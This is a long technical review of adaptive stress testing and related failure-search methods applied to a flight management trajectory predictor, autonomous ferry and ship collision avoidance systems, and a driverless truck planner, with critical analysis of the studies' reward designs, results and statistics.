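The controllers in the earlier tests respond to each disturbance as it happens, but a trajectory predictor receives a complete flight plan and calculates the whole path at once. A search that picks one disturbance at a time therefore cannot tell whether it is nearing a failure until the end. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, adapted AST to this situation. They tested the predictor of a commercial system that was still in development. Three of them worked for GE's aviation or research divisions.

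### From a flight plan to a path

A flight management system is the onboard software that plans a route, tracks the aircraft's position and guides the autopilot. The crew's flight plan lists the origin, the destination and the waypoints, which are positions the aircraft should pass. The system's trajectory predictor combines the plan with the forecast winds, the aircraft's weight and a setting that balances fuel cost against arrival time. For the same inputs, it always outputs the same path of straight segments and turning arcs, which the guidance software uses to command the autopilot.

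A predictor can fail by producing a path that the aircraft cannot fly, or through a programming fault. Moss and colleagues looked for a fault that shows up as an inconsistency in the output. The length of an arc should equal its angle in radians times its radius, so a 90-degree turn with a radius of 5 nautical miles is about 7.9 nautical miles long. A run counts as a failure if the predicted length of any arc differs from this product by more than 10 feet.

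In his master's thesis, *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss (2021) lists three other candidates: a kink where a straight segment meets a turn, a gap between two segments, and a sudden change of course between them. He analysed all three and judged them inadequate.

Certification relies on tests derived from the software's written requirements. During development, engineers also run the predictor on combinations of waypoints from a database of real routes. Moss and colleagues wanted to find problems that the requirements-based tests would miss.

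### The flight plans that the search can create

Every simulated flight goes from San Francisco to Los Angeles through 12 waypoints. The search chooses a random seed for each waypoint, and the seed determines four numbers, each drawn from its own normal distribution.

| Quantity | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from the previous waypoint | 180° | 45° |
| Distance from the previous waypoint | 50 nautical miles | 30 nautical miles |
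| Wind direction | −88.5° | 39.5° |
| Wind speed | 66.8 knots | 24.4 knots |

An expert set the waypoint values, and the wind values come from weather observations. The paper lists the spreads in a covariance matrix, but its published likelihoods fit only if the matrix entries are standard deviations.

These flight plans do not look much like real ones. Twelve legs of 50 nautical miles add up to 600, about twice the direct distance between the two airports. Moss and colleagues illustrate a failure in which the fault occurs about 140 nautical miles west of San Francisco, over the Pacific. About 5 percent of the sampled distances are negative, which has no obvious meaning for a route. A failure that is likely under this model may therefore be very unlikely in airline service.

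### One reward at the end of the run

The usual AST reward arrives partly at every step. Moss and colleagues could have run the predictor on a partial plan after each waypoint, but they considered this prohibitively expensive. Their search gives no reward until the plan is complete, then runs the predictor once and calculates:

- log p − d, if the run does not fail
- 100 × (log p − d), if it does.

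Here p is the density of the whole flight plan and d is the miss distance, defined as 100 × ln(10 feet / D), where D is the largest arc discrepancy on the path. d is 0 when D is at the 10-foot threshold and negative when D is larger.

Delaying the reward has no effect on which path is best, because the log densities have the same sum whether the solver receives them one by one or together. The change that matters is that d continues to count after a failure. In the standard reward, all failures earn the same event reward and differ only in likelihood. Here, the search ranks failures by

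p × (D / 10 feet)¹⁰⁰.

A 10 percent larger discrepancy therefore outweighs a density up to about 13,800 times lower. Moss and colleagues chose the factor of 100 to keep the likelihood from dominating the miss distance, but it makes severity dominate instead, so the search no longer looks for the most likely failure.

The gust example shows the effect. Suppose the vehicle's total drift takes the place of the arc discrepancy, with 6 as the threshold.

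| Gusts | Failure | Log density | −d | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9, 1.9, 1.9 | No | −8.17 | −5.1 | −13 |
| 2, 2, 2 | Yes | −8.76 | 0 | −876 |
| 3, 3, 3 | Yes | −16.26 | 40.5 | 2,430 |
| 5.77, 5.77, 5.77 | Yes | −52.76 | 106 | 5,330 |

The best path is now three gusts of 5.77, with a probability density about 10¹⁹ times lower than that of three gusts of 2. The most likely failure scores far worse than a near miss because the factor of 100 meant to reward failures also multiplies negative scores.

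The reward can also score a flight plan that causes a failure below one that doesn't. A typical plan has a log density of about −237, and a typical run without a failure scores about −640. If an arc in such a plan were wrong by 50 feet, the run would count as a failure and score about −7,600. Only discrepancies above about 100 feet score better than an ordinary run. This probably did little harm in the study, since the failures it found were much larger, but the same reward would steer a search away from small errors in another program. A fixed bonus for failure, added instead of multiplied, would avoid the problem.

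### The modified tree search

The solver is the same tree search over seeds used in the ACAS X tests, but with a tighter limit on adding new seeds. After 5,000 runs, it has tried about 130 seeds for the first waypoint. As in those tests, when a run goes beyond the tree, the remaining seeds are chosen at random.

At one step about halfway through this random part, the search uses the seed with the best average so far instead of a random one. This makes more sense here than it would have for ACAS X, where a seed's effect depended on the state of the encounter. The waypoint distribution is the same at every step, so a seed always produces the same wind and the same offset from the previous waypoint. A seed that puts two waypoints almost on top of each other at the start of a route also does so in the middle. Moss and colleagues credit this step with finding failures sooner.

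The settings also make the search keep returning to any branch where it finds a severe failure. Judging by the published averages, a typical failure scored about 87,000 points, while the exploration bonus never exceeds about 30. After one such failure, the search could run a branch about 3,000 times without finding another before the bonus made it switch to a different branch.

### The results

Moss and colleagues gave each method 5,000 runs of the predictor. The first baseline was direct Monte Carlo sampling from the distributions above, and the second sampled real routes from the database. The third was the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of flight plans, keeps the ones closest to failure, fits a new distribution to them and draws the next batch from that distribution. The discrepancies in the table follow from the published miss distances, assuming natural logarithms.

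| Method | Runs that failed | First failure at run | Largest arc discrepancy | Density of failures relative to direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes from the database | 0 | None | 2 inches | Not applicable |
| Direct sampling | 5 | 128 | 130 nautical miles | 1 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 | 79 nautical miles | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ |
| AST | 4,394 | 61 | 159 nautical miles | 13.1 |

AST made the predictor fail in 88 percent of its runs, compared with 0.1 percent for direct sampling and 0.48 percent for the cross-entropy method. These rates are a poor measure of how many different faults each method found, because AST returned to the same branches and, as Moss and colleagues acknowledge, some of its failures differ only slightly. They also ran each method from a single initial seed, so a repeat could easily change the order in which the methods found their first failure.

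The evidence that AST found likelier failures than direct sampling is weak. The paper defines the last column as a ratio of logarithms, but the numbers only make sense as ratios of densities. A ratio of 13.1 is a difference of 2.6 in log density. Each flight plan consists of 48 random numbers, so the log densities of ordinary plans have a standard deviation of about 4.9. An average over the five failures from direct sampling is therefore uncertain by about 2.2, so the difference could be due to chance.

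Much more likely failures may also exist. The most likely plan has a log density of −213, and placing one waypoint on top of the previous one lowers it by only 1.4. If the resulting plan made the predictor fail, its log density would be about 20 higher than that of the average failure AST found. Moss found that duplicate waypoints cause a failure only in some arrangements, so the most likely failure may have a lower log density than this. But the reward favours severity so strongly that it does little to steer the search towards that failure.

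Adaptive stress testing outperformed the cross-entropy method, but that baseline had a poor starting distribution. To encourage waypoints close together, Moss and colleagues set the initial mean distance between them to 1 nautical mile instead of 50, and the standard deviation to 3 instead of 30. The method then converged on a local optimum, with an average discrepancy of about a quarter of an inch, smaller than that of direct sampling. The starting distribution explains only about 10 of the 369 points by which its failures fell short in log density, so the fitted distributions evidently moved far from ordinary flight plans.

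Moss writes in his thesis that the cross-entropy method can miss the best solution unless it has a wide starting distribution and enough runs. He developed a version that fits a statistical model, which is quick to evaluate, to all the runs so far and uses it to suggest new ones. He tested both methods on an artificial function with many local optima, starting far from the best one and using 100 evaluations. The ordinary method ended an average of 139 units from the best optimum, and the new version ended 18 units away. He does not report trying the new version on the trajectory predictor, where it would have been a stronger competitor.

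### A poor signal of closeness

All the methods had trouble with the miss distance, which Moss and colleagues call a noisy measure of how close a run is to failure. The typical discrepancy was about 2 inches in direct sampling and half an inch on real routes, but roughly 100 nautical miles in the failures found by AST. The small discrepancies look like rounding errors, which may explain the noise, since a route with a 2-inch error is not obviously closer to triggering the fault than one with a half-inch error. For roughly the first 500 runs, the tree search behaved much like direct sampling.

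The distance between neighbouring waypoints might have been a more useful signal, since that is what the failures had in common. But testers learned this only after the search, and a signal built around one known cause would draw later searches away from other causes.

### What the developers received

Many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row. Some of the failures that only adaptive stress testing found came from waypoints that were close but not identical. In the illustrated case, the waypoints are 486 feet apart, which an airliner at cruising speed covers in less than a second, and the predicted turn continues about 3 nautical miles past its intended end. This case is the most informative result because a check for exact duplicates would miss it.

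Moss and colleagues gave the engineers the failing flight plans as input files that reproduce each failure exactly. They do not report which line of code was at fault or whether anyone changed it. They note that assessing the effect on flight operations would require running each case through the complete flight management system with a simulated aircraft.

The work continued until at least 2021. *POMDPStressTesting.jl* (Moss, 2021), which describes the study's open-source software, reports that the software was in use to find problems during development and mentions research on driverless cars and lunar rovers. Four of the original researchers contributed to *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Software* (Hochwarth, Lee and colleagues, 2021), which presents AST as a promising way to find unusual faults in flight management and other aerospace software. Ecosyste.ms,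 which tracks open-source projects, dates the last change to the package to February 2024.

### How much the sequence adds

A step-by-step search is most useful when each step gives the search new information. In the ACAS X tests, the software issued advisories during the encounter, and the right moment for a turn depended on them. The trajectory predictor does nothing until all 12 waypoints are in place, so the search cannot react to its behaviour while choosing them. The distribution of the next waypoint is also always the same, so the task is mathematically equivalent to choosing 48 numbers at once.

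The tree's one remaining benefit is that the search can keep a promising beginning and vary the rest. This helps when the first few waypoints cause the fault. If the fault lies between the eighth and ninth waypoints, a shallow tree leaves both to chance, and the search has to rely on its inserted seed to reproduce the fault. The search also doesn't have to choose the offsets in flight order. It could choose the last one first without changing which flight plans are possible or how likely they are.

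A simpler method, which Moss and colleagues did not test, could start from any failing plan, change one waypoint at a time and keep the changes that make the plan more likely while the predictor still fails. Direct sampling found a failure within 128 runs, which would have left more than 4,800 runs for this method. Moss and colleagues also let the search choose only seeds, although Moss's software can set the disturbances directly. With direct control, a solver could move two waypoints gradually closer together and find the distance at which the predictor begins to fail. It cannot do this with seeds because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated waypoints.

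The sequential form was better suited to an earlier study of flight software, published by Lee and others in 2019. According to Moss and colleagues, that study had access to the full flight management system and added sensor noise while a simulated aircraft was flying. In that setting the software reacts to each error, so the search can choose later errors that exploit the reaction.

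## Ship collision avoidance and control systems

A ship's collision avoidance system reacts to other traffic throughout a voyage, as ACAS X does during an encounter. Ships respond so slowly, though, that a change of course may take minutes to have much effect. Researchers in Norway have applied adaptive stress testing to a small passenger ferry and to a ship on a longer passage.

### An autonomous passenger ferry

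Hjelmeland, Eriksen and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of Failure Modes in the Collision Avoidance System of an Autonomous Ferry*, used a solver to steer another vessel near a simulated ferry by setting the other vessel's forward, sideways and turning accelerations at fixed intervals. A run counted as a failure if the two collided.

The ferry's software was not responsible for most of the first collisions, just as the car was often not at fault at the pedestrian crossing. The researchers therefore changed the optimisation problem and compared four versions of it. They then grouped the failures with a clustering algorithm that can match two runs even if the same manoeuvre happens earlier in one of them. Hjelmeland (2022) tested two avoidance strategies in a master's thesis on the same method and found failures that suggested possible improvements to both. He recommended combining the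 search with tools that generate starting situations.

*Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, a 2024 follow-up by Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel, describes individual failures in more detail. They tested an earlier version of the software for milliAmpere 2, a ferry that carried about 1,500 passengers across a canal in Trondheim during a three-week trial in 2022. The ferry follows a fixed route and avoids other vessels only by changing speed, between 1.2 metres per second forwards and 0.2 backwards. Its planner updates its information about other vessels every 4 seconds.

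The planner surrounds each vessel with a diamond-shaped region that extends 32.5 metres ahead and 22.5 metres to the sides and behind. A run fails if the ferry enters the true region. Because the region allows for the size of both vessels and adds a safety margin, some runs counted as collisions would be near misses on the water.

Most of the early failures were again uninformative because other vessels ran into the ferry while it was stationary. Vatle and colleagues then counted a collision only if the ferry was moving, but a moving ferry is not necessarily at fault. In one published failure, a vessel heading west at about 4.6 metres per second turned south towards the ferry 7 seconds before the collision. In that time, the ferry could have shifted its position by at most about 7 metres by changing speed, which is little compared with a 32.5-metre region.

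A failure with two vessels is more useful. The ferry was between them and planned to pass behind the second, which then quickly changed course and blocked it. They collided 3.6 seconds after the planner's last update, just before the next one. A vessel moving at 4.6 metres per second covers about 18 metres between updates, so engineers could test whether more frequent updates or a larger margin would prevent such a collision.

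Vatle and colleagues compared two ways of connecting the search to the simulator. In the first, the solver receives the vessels' positions and sets the disturbances directly. In the second, it chooses only random seeds. In 50,000 runs each, the first found 4,493 failures (9.0 percent) and the second 4,035 (8.1 percent), so hiding the state made little difference here. The counts come from one search of each kind and include repeats of similar failures. They did not compare either version with random sampling.

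### Separately built models that run together

Co-simulation lets testers run models from different suppliers together without access to their internals. The models exchange values at fixed moments, called communication points, and run independently in between. If these points were one second apart, the rudder model would calculate a force from the latest steering command, and the hull model would use that force for the next second.

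Sitorus and colleagues built their simulated ship this way, with separate models for the hull, machinery, rudder, autopilot, speed control, route, wind, current and collision avoidance. Each model is a file in a standard format, the Functional Mock-up Interface, and a program called an orchestrator runs the models and passes values between them. Testers can replace the collision avoidance software by exchanging one file.

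Sadjina, Kyllingstad and Skjong argue in *Decreasing Risk in the Design of Large Coupled Systems* (2025) that when parts of a co-simulation are hidden, a search may still be able to use the visible structure and the values that pass between models. The solver that Sitorus and colleagues trained does this to some extent. It receives the rudder and throttle commands that enter and leave the collision avoidance software, so it can detect when the software has intervened, but not why.

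A single supplier's model that draws its own uncontrolled random numbers would prevent an exact replay of a co-simulation. Sitorus and colleagues wrapped their co-simulation in a program with two functions. The reset function loads a traffic situation and runs it to the first decision, and the step function runs it to the next. They describe restarting a run but not saving one halfway to resume later. Their solver does not need to resume runs because it learns from complete ones.

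Tree search benefits more from resuming a saved simulation, because it returns to the same early states thousands of times. Lytskjold and Mengshoel (2023), in *Speeding up Adaptive Stress Testing*, proposed saving the state of a deterministic ferry simulator as the search commits to its early choices. This would save about half of the simulator steps if the search moved its starting point through the whole run and spent equal effort at each step. Starting from the saved state gives the same result as replaying the run, but committing to early choices can discard the best path. The method also requires a simulator that can start from any state, which they acknowledge is a step away from black-box testing. In a co-simulation, every supplier's model would have to support this.

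### Two ships steered towards a third

Sitorus and colleagues tested a deliberately simple system. It predicts how close each nearby ship will come and when, and treats any approaching ship that will soon pass within a set distance as a threat. When it detects a threat, it halves the throttle and turns a fixed angle to starboard (right). If there are several threats, it responds only to the one with the highest risk score, a known weakness.

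The simulation contains the ship under test, called the own ship, and two target ships. A traffic generator by DNV, a Norwegian ship classification company, creates the starting situations. It arranges head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters that develop 40 to 60 minutes into the voyage. The own ship travels at 6 knots, about 3 metres per second.

The solver steers the target ships only by setting waypoints. When a ship comes within 300 metres of its current waypoint, the solver sets the next one by choosing a turn of up to 30 degrees and a distance. Each ship can receive at most five new waypoints, and afterwards it heads for its original destination. If only one ship needs a waypoint, the solver still produces values for both, but the simulator ignores the other ship's values.

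A run fails if the own ship hits a target ship or stays too far from its planned route for too long. A run ends without a failure if the own ship arrives or the target ships hit each other. An earlier version of the method, with one target ship, found only near-collisions.

### A reward for aiming at the ship

The solver receives 0 for a run that ends in failure. Otherwise, it receives a penalty for each of the two target ships, which grows with the logarithm of that ship's final distance from the own ship, and the reward is the average of the two penalties. A collision needs only one target ship, so averaging also rewards the solver for bringing the second ship closer when it plays no part in the failure.

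At each decision before the end, the reward has two more parts. The first discourages abrupt changes in the turning angle. If x is the change since the last waypoint and f is a truncated normal density centred on 0, this part is proportional to

[log f(x) − log f(0)] / [log f(0) − log f(x_max)].

Sitorus and colleagues present this as a likelihood, but for a normal density the formula simplifies to −(x/x_max)². The standard deviation cancels out, so the reward would be the same however often real ships changed their turns.

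The penalty also applies to the change in the turn from one waypoint to the next, rather than to the size of the turn. In the waypoint formula as printed, each turn is measured from the direction of the previous leg. A ship that turns 30 degrees to the right at all five waypoints therefore ends up pointing almost backwards, but is penalised only for the first turn. A ship that turns 30 degrees once and then holds its new course, which is much more ordinary behaviour, is penalised again when its turn goes back to 0.

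The second part is a bonus for choosing a turn close to an interception course, and it is largest at the first waypoints. If no interception is possible, the reward depends on how close the ship has come so far. This helps the solver find collisions, but it also changes which collisions score best. For example, a collision in which the own ship turns away from one target ship and into the path of another that has kept to its route would expose the known weakness in the software, but it could earn less than one in which a target ship aimed at the own ship from the start. The search therefore looks for smooth interceptions rather than the most likely failure.

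### The results for three learning algorithms

Sitorus and colleagues compared three reinforcement learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far the network can change in each update. Recurrent PPO adds a memory of earlier observations. Soft actor-critic reuses old runs and rewards varied choices. The researchers trained each algorithm five times on 100 traffic situations, then tested the trained network on the same situations.

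| Algorithm | Average share of situations with a collision | Range over five trainings | Average training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent PPO | 66.8% | 64 to 69% | 5.4 days |
| PPO | 65.2% | 58 to 71% | 6.0 days |
| Soft actor-critic | 51.8% | 43 to 57% | 7.1 days |

They conclude that memory appears particularly useful when the solver sees only part of the state. The evidence is weak, because the average difference between the first two rows is 1.6 points and the version without memory did better in three of the five pairs of trainings. The recurrent version gave steadier results, but with five trainings each, that could also be chance. Soft actor-critic was clearly worse on average, although it found a collision in one situation where the other two did not. It sent a slow target ship across at a wide angle and then turned it sharply.

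The study does not compare the search with random sampling or any other kind of method, so it is hard to say how good 67 percent is. Some collisions might happen if the target ships followed their original routes, which would take only 100 runs to check. Training used 10 million decisions, or roughly 1.5 million runs, about 15,000 for each situation. Random waypoints might have found many of the same collisions in the same number of runs. In some situations no collision was possible, because the target ships were too slow or too far away.

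Sitorus and colleagues also replaced the software with a version that turns to port (the left). The solver trained against the original caused collisions in 19 percent of situations with the new version, down from 68 percent. After another 10 million decisions, with one of the two versions chosen at random for each run, it reached 55 percent. The drop to 19 percent is therefore weak evidence about which version is safer, because it mainly reflects that the solver had learned to exploit a turn to starboard. Engineers who update their software and rerun an old solver could easily mistake such a drop for an improvement.

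The scores come from the situations used in training, so they do not show how well the solver would do in new ones.

### What a likely disturbance means at sea

The ACAS X tests took pilots' commands from a model fitted to radar data. Neither the 2024 ferry study nor the co-simulation study has a comparable model for ships.

| | Vatle and colleagues | Sitorus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the solver sets | Speed and heading of other vessels, and errors in the planner's estimates | The next turn and distance for each target ship |
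| How often | Every second | At each waypoint, at most five times per ship |
| What counts as unlikely | Speeds and headings far from the expected ones, and large errors | A turn unlike the previous one |
| Wind and current | None | Included for the own ship, but the solver doesn't control them |
| Traffic rules for other vessels | None | None once the solver takes over |

The ferry model treats each second's target heading as a separate draw centred on the vessel's original heading. If a vessel turns two standard deviations from its original heading and holds that course for 50 seconds, the log density falls by 100. A swerve of the same size in the last 7 seconds lowers it by only 14. The skipper who holds the new course has made one decision, but the model penalises it 50 times. The model therefore favours brief, late swerves like the one in the first ferry collision.

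Waypoints suit the slow movement of ships better than frequent changes in acceleration, because a vessel normally chooses a course and keeps it for a while. Sitorus and colleagues argue that the frequent changes in the 2022 ferry study can produce jerky paths and vessels that steer continuously towards the ferry. Waypoints prevent the jerkiness, but the interception bonus reintroduces some of the pursuit.

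A current stays nearly the same from one minute to the next, so its likelihood should count once per run, like that of a starting position, and not at every step. Even a moderate current could matter for a ferry with a top speed of 1.2 metres per second, but the 2024 study assumes a calm sea without wind. Its search therefore cannot find a collision caused by the ferry drifting while it waits for another vessel.

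The international collision regulations also affect what other vessels are likely to do. In a crossing, for example, one vessel normally has to give way while the other keeps its course and speed. DNV's generator uses these roles to arrange the encounters, but the solver can ignore them without penalty. A better disturbance model could assign a low probability to a vessel leaving a course it should hold, and a higher probability to a vessel giving way late. Recorded ship tracks could be used to estimate these probabilities.

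The ferry complicates this because its planner does not fully follow the regulations, which rely more on changes of course than of speed. Other skippers may expect it to turn, and may respond differently when it only slows down. Their likely behaviour would then depend on the ferry's, so a distribution centred on their original speed and heading would give the wrong likelihoods, even if testers fitted it to recorded traffic between ordinary vessels.

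## A commercial driverless truck: one likely failure or a sample of many

Warner and colleagues disturbed only what the truck perceives, so they did not need a model of how other drivers behave. In their July 2026 study, they tested planning software from Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. Torc's *The collaboration aims to advance autonomous trucking safety through cutting-edge AI research* (2025) gives 2027 as the company's target for driverless long-haul trucks in the United States. Torc helped fund the study and employs three of its nine authors. One of them, Jerry Lopez, had already called adaptive stress testing one of two key techniques for safer driverless vehicles, according to FleetOwner's *Torc joins Stanford to make autonomous trucks safer*.

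### Errors in one vehicle's position

The planner generates long paths, chooses among them using a ranked set of rules, and adjusts the chosen path for safety and comfort. Separate safety overrides can intervene. Warner and colleagues left this software unchanged and exchanged messages with it from outside.

In the test, another vehicle merges into the truck's lane on a highway. At each time step, the search adds two errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position, one along the road and one across it. The run fails if the truck and the vehicle collide. The error along the road has a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2 centimetres for every metre of distance, so it is 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead. The error across the road has a standard deviation of 20 centimetres plus about 6 millimetres for every metre of distance.

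These spreads are the largest that the accuracy requirement permits, but the model draws each step's errors independently, and real errors often persist. If each pair of gusts in the toy example had a correlation of 0.5, the vehicle would fail about once in 140 runs instead of once in 3,800, even though each gust would still have a standard deviation of 1. A sensor that places a vehicle a metre off in the same direction for several seconds could therefore meet the requirement and still be more dangerous than the modelled one.

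The AST reward has the usual three parts. A run without a collision loses 5,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre between the vehicles at their closest. Soft actor-critic, one of the algorithms that Sitorus and colleagues tried on ships, trained the network.

The results depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes in each update. In trials of 300 runs each, 96 percent of runs ended in a collision at the default rate, but only 3 percent did at a rate about three times higher or six times lower.

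### The most likely failure and a typical one

Warner and colleagues compared AST with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), which has a different aim. It tries to draw samples from the distribution over failures:

p(x | failure) = p(x) / P(failure) if the path x fails, and 0 if it does not.

Here p(x) is the path likelihood and P(failure) is the total probability of failure. AST looks for the highest point of this distribution, whereas DiFS tries to return each kind of failure in proportion to how often it occurs naturally.

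The probability density of failing runs is highest when all three gusts equal 2. The gusts are usually less equal in failing runs, and the strongest and weakest differ by about 1.7 on average. All three are within 0.5 of each other in only about 7 percent of failing runs.

The difference grows with the number of steps. Suppose the vehicle meets 100 gusts and fails if they sum to 35 or more, which happens about once in 4,300 runs. The most likely failure is a steady breeze of 0.35. In a typical failing run, the wind looks ordinary, and about 35 of the 100 gusts push the vehicle to the left. The density of such a run is roughly 10²² times lower than that of the steady breeze, but there are so many of these runs that they make up nearly all of the failure probability.

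The most likely path can also point engineers to the wrong fault. Suppose the vehicle with three gusts has a second defect that locks its steering whenever all three gusts are between 1.9 and 1.95. The most likely failure is now 1.9, 1.9, 1.9, with 1.8 times the density of 2, 2, 2. But the steering defect causes only about one failure in 8,700, because so few combinations of gusts trigger it. AST would return a failure caused by the steering defect, while a sample of 1,000 failures would probably not include one.

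### How diffusion-based failure sampling works

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to generate new data similar to its training examples. During training, the algorithm adds random noise to the examples, and the network learns to remove it. To generate something new, the network starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps. Many image generators work this way, but here the output is a sequence of disturbances.

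Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, train such a model in rounds:

1. They draw disturbance paths from the disturbance model, run the simulator on each, and record its robustness.
2. They set a threshold that a fixed share of the runs, such as the worst half, falls below.
3. They train the diffusion model on the paths together with their robustness, so that it learns which disturbances lead to which result. After the first round, they use only paths below the previous threshold.
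4. They ask the model for paths with robustness values between the threshold and failure, and run the simulator on these.
5. They add the results to the data, lower the threshold and repeat until it reaches the failure level.

In the gust example, a first batch of 10,000 runs contains only two or three failures, but half of the runs drift to the right. The next round therefore targets drifts between 0 and 6, and the one after that targets drifts between about 3 and 6. Each round starts from the most dangerous runs so far.

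As printed, the algorithm uses the disturbance model only for the first batch. Later rounds train the network partly on its own output, without correcting for likelihood, so an early mistake can carry over into the final sample. We can know whether the sample is representative only by comparing it with failures found by direct sampling.

Delecki and colleagues did this on five test problems. One was a simulated lunar lander that misjudges its position and tilt and fails if it lands outside its pad. It failed in about 5.6 of every 10 million landings, so collecting 1,000 failures took 2 billion landings and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. Another problem was a system that pulls an F-16 fighter out of a dive, with errors in six measurements at each of 200 steps.

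They trained each method five times with the same number of simulations. The table gives average results for these two problems. Coverage is the share of true failures with at least one generated path close to them.

| Problem | Method | Generated runs that fail | Coverage of true failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | DiFS | 67% | 88% |
| Lunar lander | AST | 91% | 3% |
| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy method | 0% | None |
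| F-16 | DiFS | 69% | 98% |
| F-16 | AST | 41% | 0.2% |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy method | 42% | 34% |

On the lander, AST produced failures most reliably, but they were nearly all alike. On the F-16, AST's result varied so much between trainings that it probably worked in about two of the five and hardly at all in the others. This is good evidence that DiFS represents the full range of failures much better than AST does. It does not show which method finds the most likely failure, because Delecki and colleagues did not compare the likelihoods of the failures.

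The cross-entropy method represents failures with a simple family of distributions, here a mixture of two bell curves, so it can miss some failures and get the proportions of others wrong. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares samples from this method and from a diffusion model with true failures in simulated encounters between two vehicles. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method produced too many failures of a rare kind and too few of two others. The diffusion model had a higher failure rate in every other scenario.

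### What the two methods found in the truck

Both methods used 1,000 training runs on the truck. For DiFS, 500 of these came directly from the noise model, and training kept the most dangerous 30 percent. The next table compares the final runs with direct Monte Carlo sampling.

| Method | Final runs | Collisions | Average log density | Typical speed difference at impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 2,000 | 0 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
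| AST | 300 | 284 | −2,870 | 13 m/s |
| DiFS | 300 | 9 | −1,491 | 11 m/s |

Finding a collision cost about 2 cents of computing time with AST and 52 cents with DiFS, not counting training, but the AST collisions largely repeated one pattern.

AST also did badly at its own task, and almost certainly did not find the most likely failure. The log density of its collisions was about 1,380 lower than that of the DiFS collisions, making them less likely by a factor of about 10⁵⁹⁹. Later collisions also score lower, because the scores cover only the steps before the collision, but this would explain the whole gap only if the AST collisions took nearly twice as long to happen. AST's average log density rose from −4,506 in training to −2,870 in the final runs, so more training might have helped.

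DiFS also found collisions, in about 3 percent of its runs. Direct sampling found none in 2,000 runs, so its collision rate is probably no more than about a twentieth of that. The other 97 percent of DiFS's runs ended safely, compared with about a third on the lander and the F-16, where it had 100,000 simulations instead of 1,000. The model had evidently not converged, so its nine collisions may not be representative. Warner and colleagues conclude that DiFS finds more likely and more diverse failures. The log densities support the first claim. Nine collisions are weak evidence for the second, and the researchers did not measure how different those collisions are.

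Warner and colleagues sorted the nine collisions by the braking needed to avoid them. In four, the truck would have had to brake at more than 7 metres per second squared, which is beyond its ability, and they call these unavoidable. They attribute the other five to the planner. In the four, the braking needed passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, so a truck with a correct estimate of the other vehicle's position might have avoided some of them by braking earlier. Ten more DiFS runs came within 1.5 seconds of a collision but did not end in one.

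Warner and colleagues also moved the merge point 5 metres in either direction and ran the trained AST network 100 times on each variation. All 200 runs ended in a collision, so the failure does not depend on the exact geometry of the original scenario.

### Summarising failures with principal components

Each failing path is a long list of errors, and engineers need to know what the paths have in common. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of lists varies most, called principal components. It can approximate each list as the average list plus scaled amounts of a few of these components.

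Warner and colleagues applied this to 300 collisions from the AST network. They automatically grouped the components into three clusters and converted each cluster back into a sequence of position errors, called an "eigenfailure". When they replayed these sequences, the truck crashed in every scenario they tried. Engineers can therefore use eigenfailures as compact test cases. They can also see when the errors are largest, which was usually just before the collision.

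The eigenfailures also revealed a problem with the search. A collision requires errors that make the other vehicle appear too far to the left, but AST first added errors to the right. Warner and colleagues attribute this to the way reinforcement learning pursues reward. But unnecessary errors lower the reward, so a fully trained network would add the errors to the right only if they helped to set up the collision.

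The analysis is less reliable for identifying causes. Warner and colleagues infer that errors along the road matter more than errors across it, partly because they vary more from one collision to the next. In the gust example, only the sum of the three gusts causes the failure, but it accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation between failing runs. The other 97 percent is in how the wind is divided among the gusts. So errors that vary little between collisions may be the ones a collision requires.

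The average path can also be enough to reproduce a failure. The average failing run has three gusts of about 2.15. These gusts cause a failure, and dividing the wind differently among them does not prevent it.

### From failures to a failure rate

AST made the truck crash in 95 percent of its final runs and DiFS in 3 percent, but neither figure is a failure rate, because both methods deliberately chose dangerous errors. Importance sampling corrects for this. Testers draw n paths from a proposal distribution q, which makes failures common, and calculate

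P(failure) ≈ (1/n) × [f(x₁) p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + f(xₙ) p(xₙ)/q(xₙ)],

where f is 1 for a path that fails and 0 for one that does not. If q produces a path 1,000 times too often, its weight p/q is one thousandth.

With gusts drawn around 2, about 390 runs are enough to estimate the failure probability to within 10 percent, compared with 376,000 for direct sampling. The ideal proposal is the distribution over failures, because every path would then have a weight equal to the failure probability and a single run would give the exact answer. But testers cannot calculate q(x) for this distribution without knowing the failure probability.

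The proposal also has to cover every important kind of failure. If the vehicle also fails when it drifts 7 metres to the left, about one in eleven failures is a drift to the left. Gusts drawn around 2 would almost never produce one, so the estimate would be about 9 percent too low, and nothing in the data would reveal the error. Mixing in some runs with gusts around −2.33 would fix this, but testers would need to know that the vehicle can fail on that side.

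For the truck, p(x) is known, and the AST network gives the density of each error it chooses, so testers could calculate the weights. But the estimate would probably be much too low, because the network repeats one pattern. DiFS is better suited to finding the different kinds of failure, but its diffusion model does not directly output the density of the paths it generates. Testers would have to approximate that density, or fit a simpler distribution to the failures and draw new runs from it.

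Warner and colleagues do not estimate a failure rate. Even an accurate rate would apply only to this merging manoeuvre under the assumed noise. To estimate collisions per mile, Torc would also need to know how often vehicles merge in this way, what errors its real sensors make, and how often the truck fails in other situations.

### Bayesian safety validation

Testers can also estimate the rate by building a cheap statistical model of where the system fails. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, use a Gaussian process, which predicts the chance of failure for every untested input and how uncertain that prediction is. In each round, they run three new tests:

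- one where the prediction is most uncertain
- one on the predicted boundary between success and failure
- one drawn at random from the predicted failures, in proportion to likelihood.

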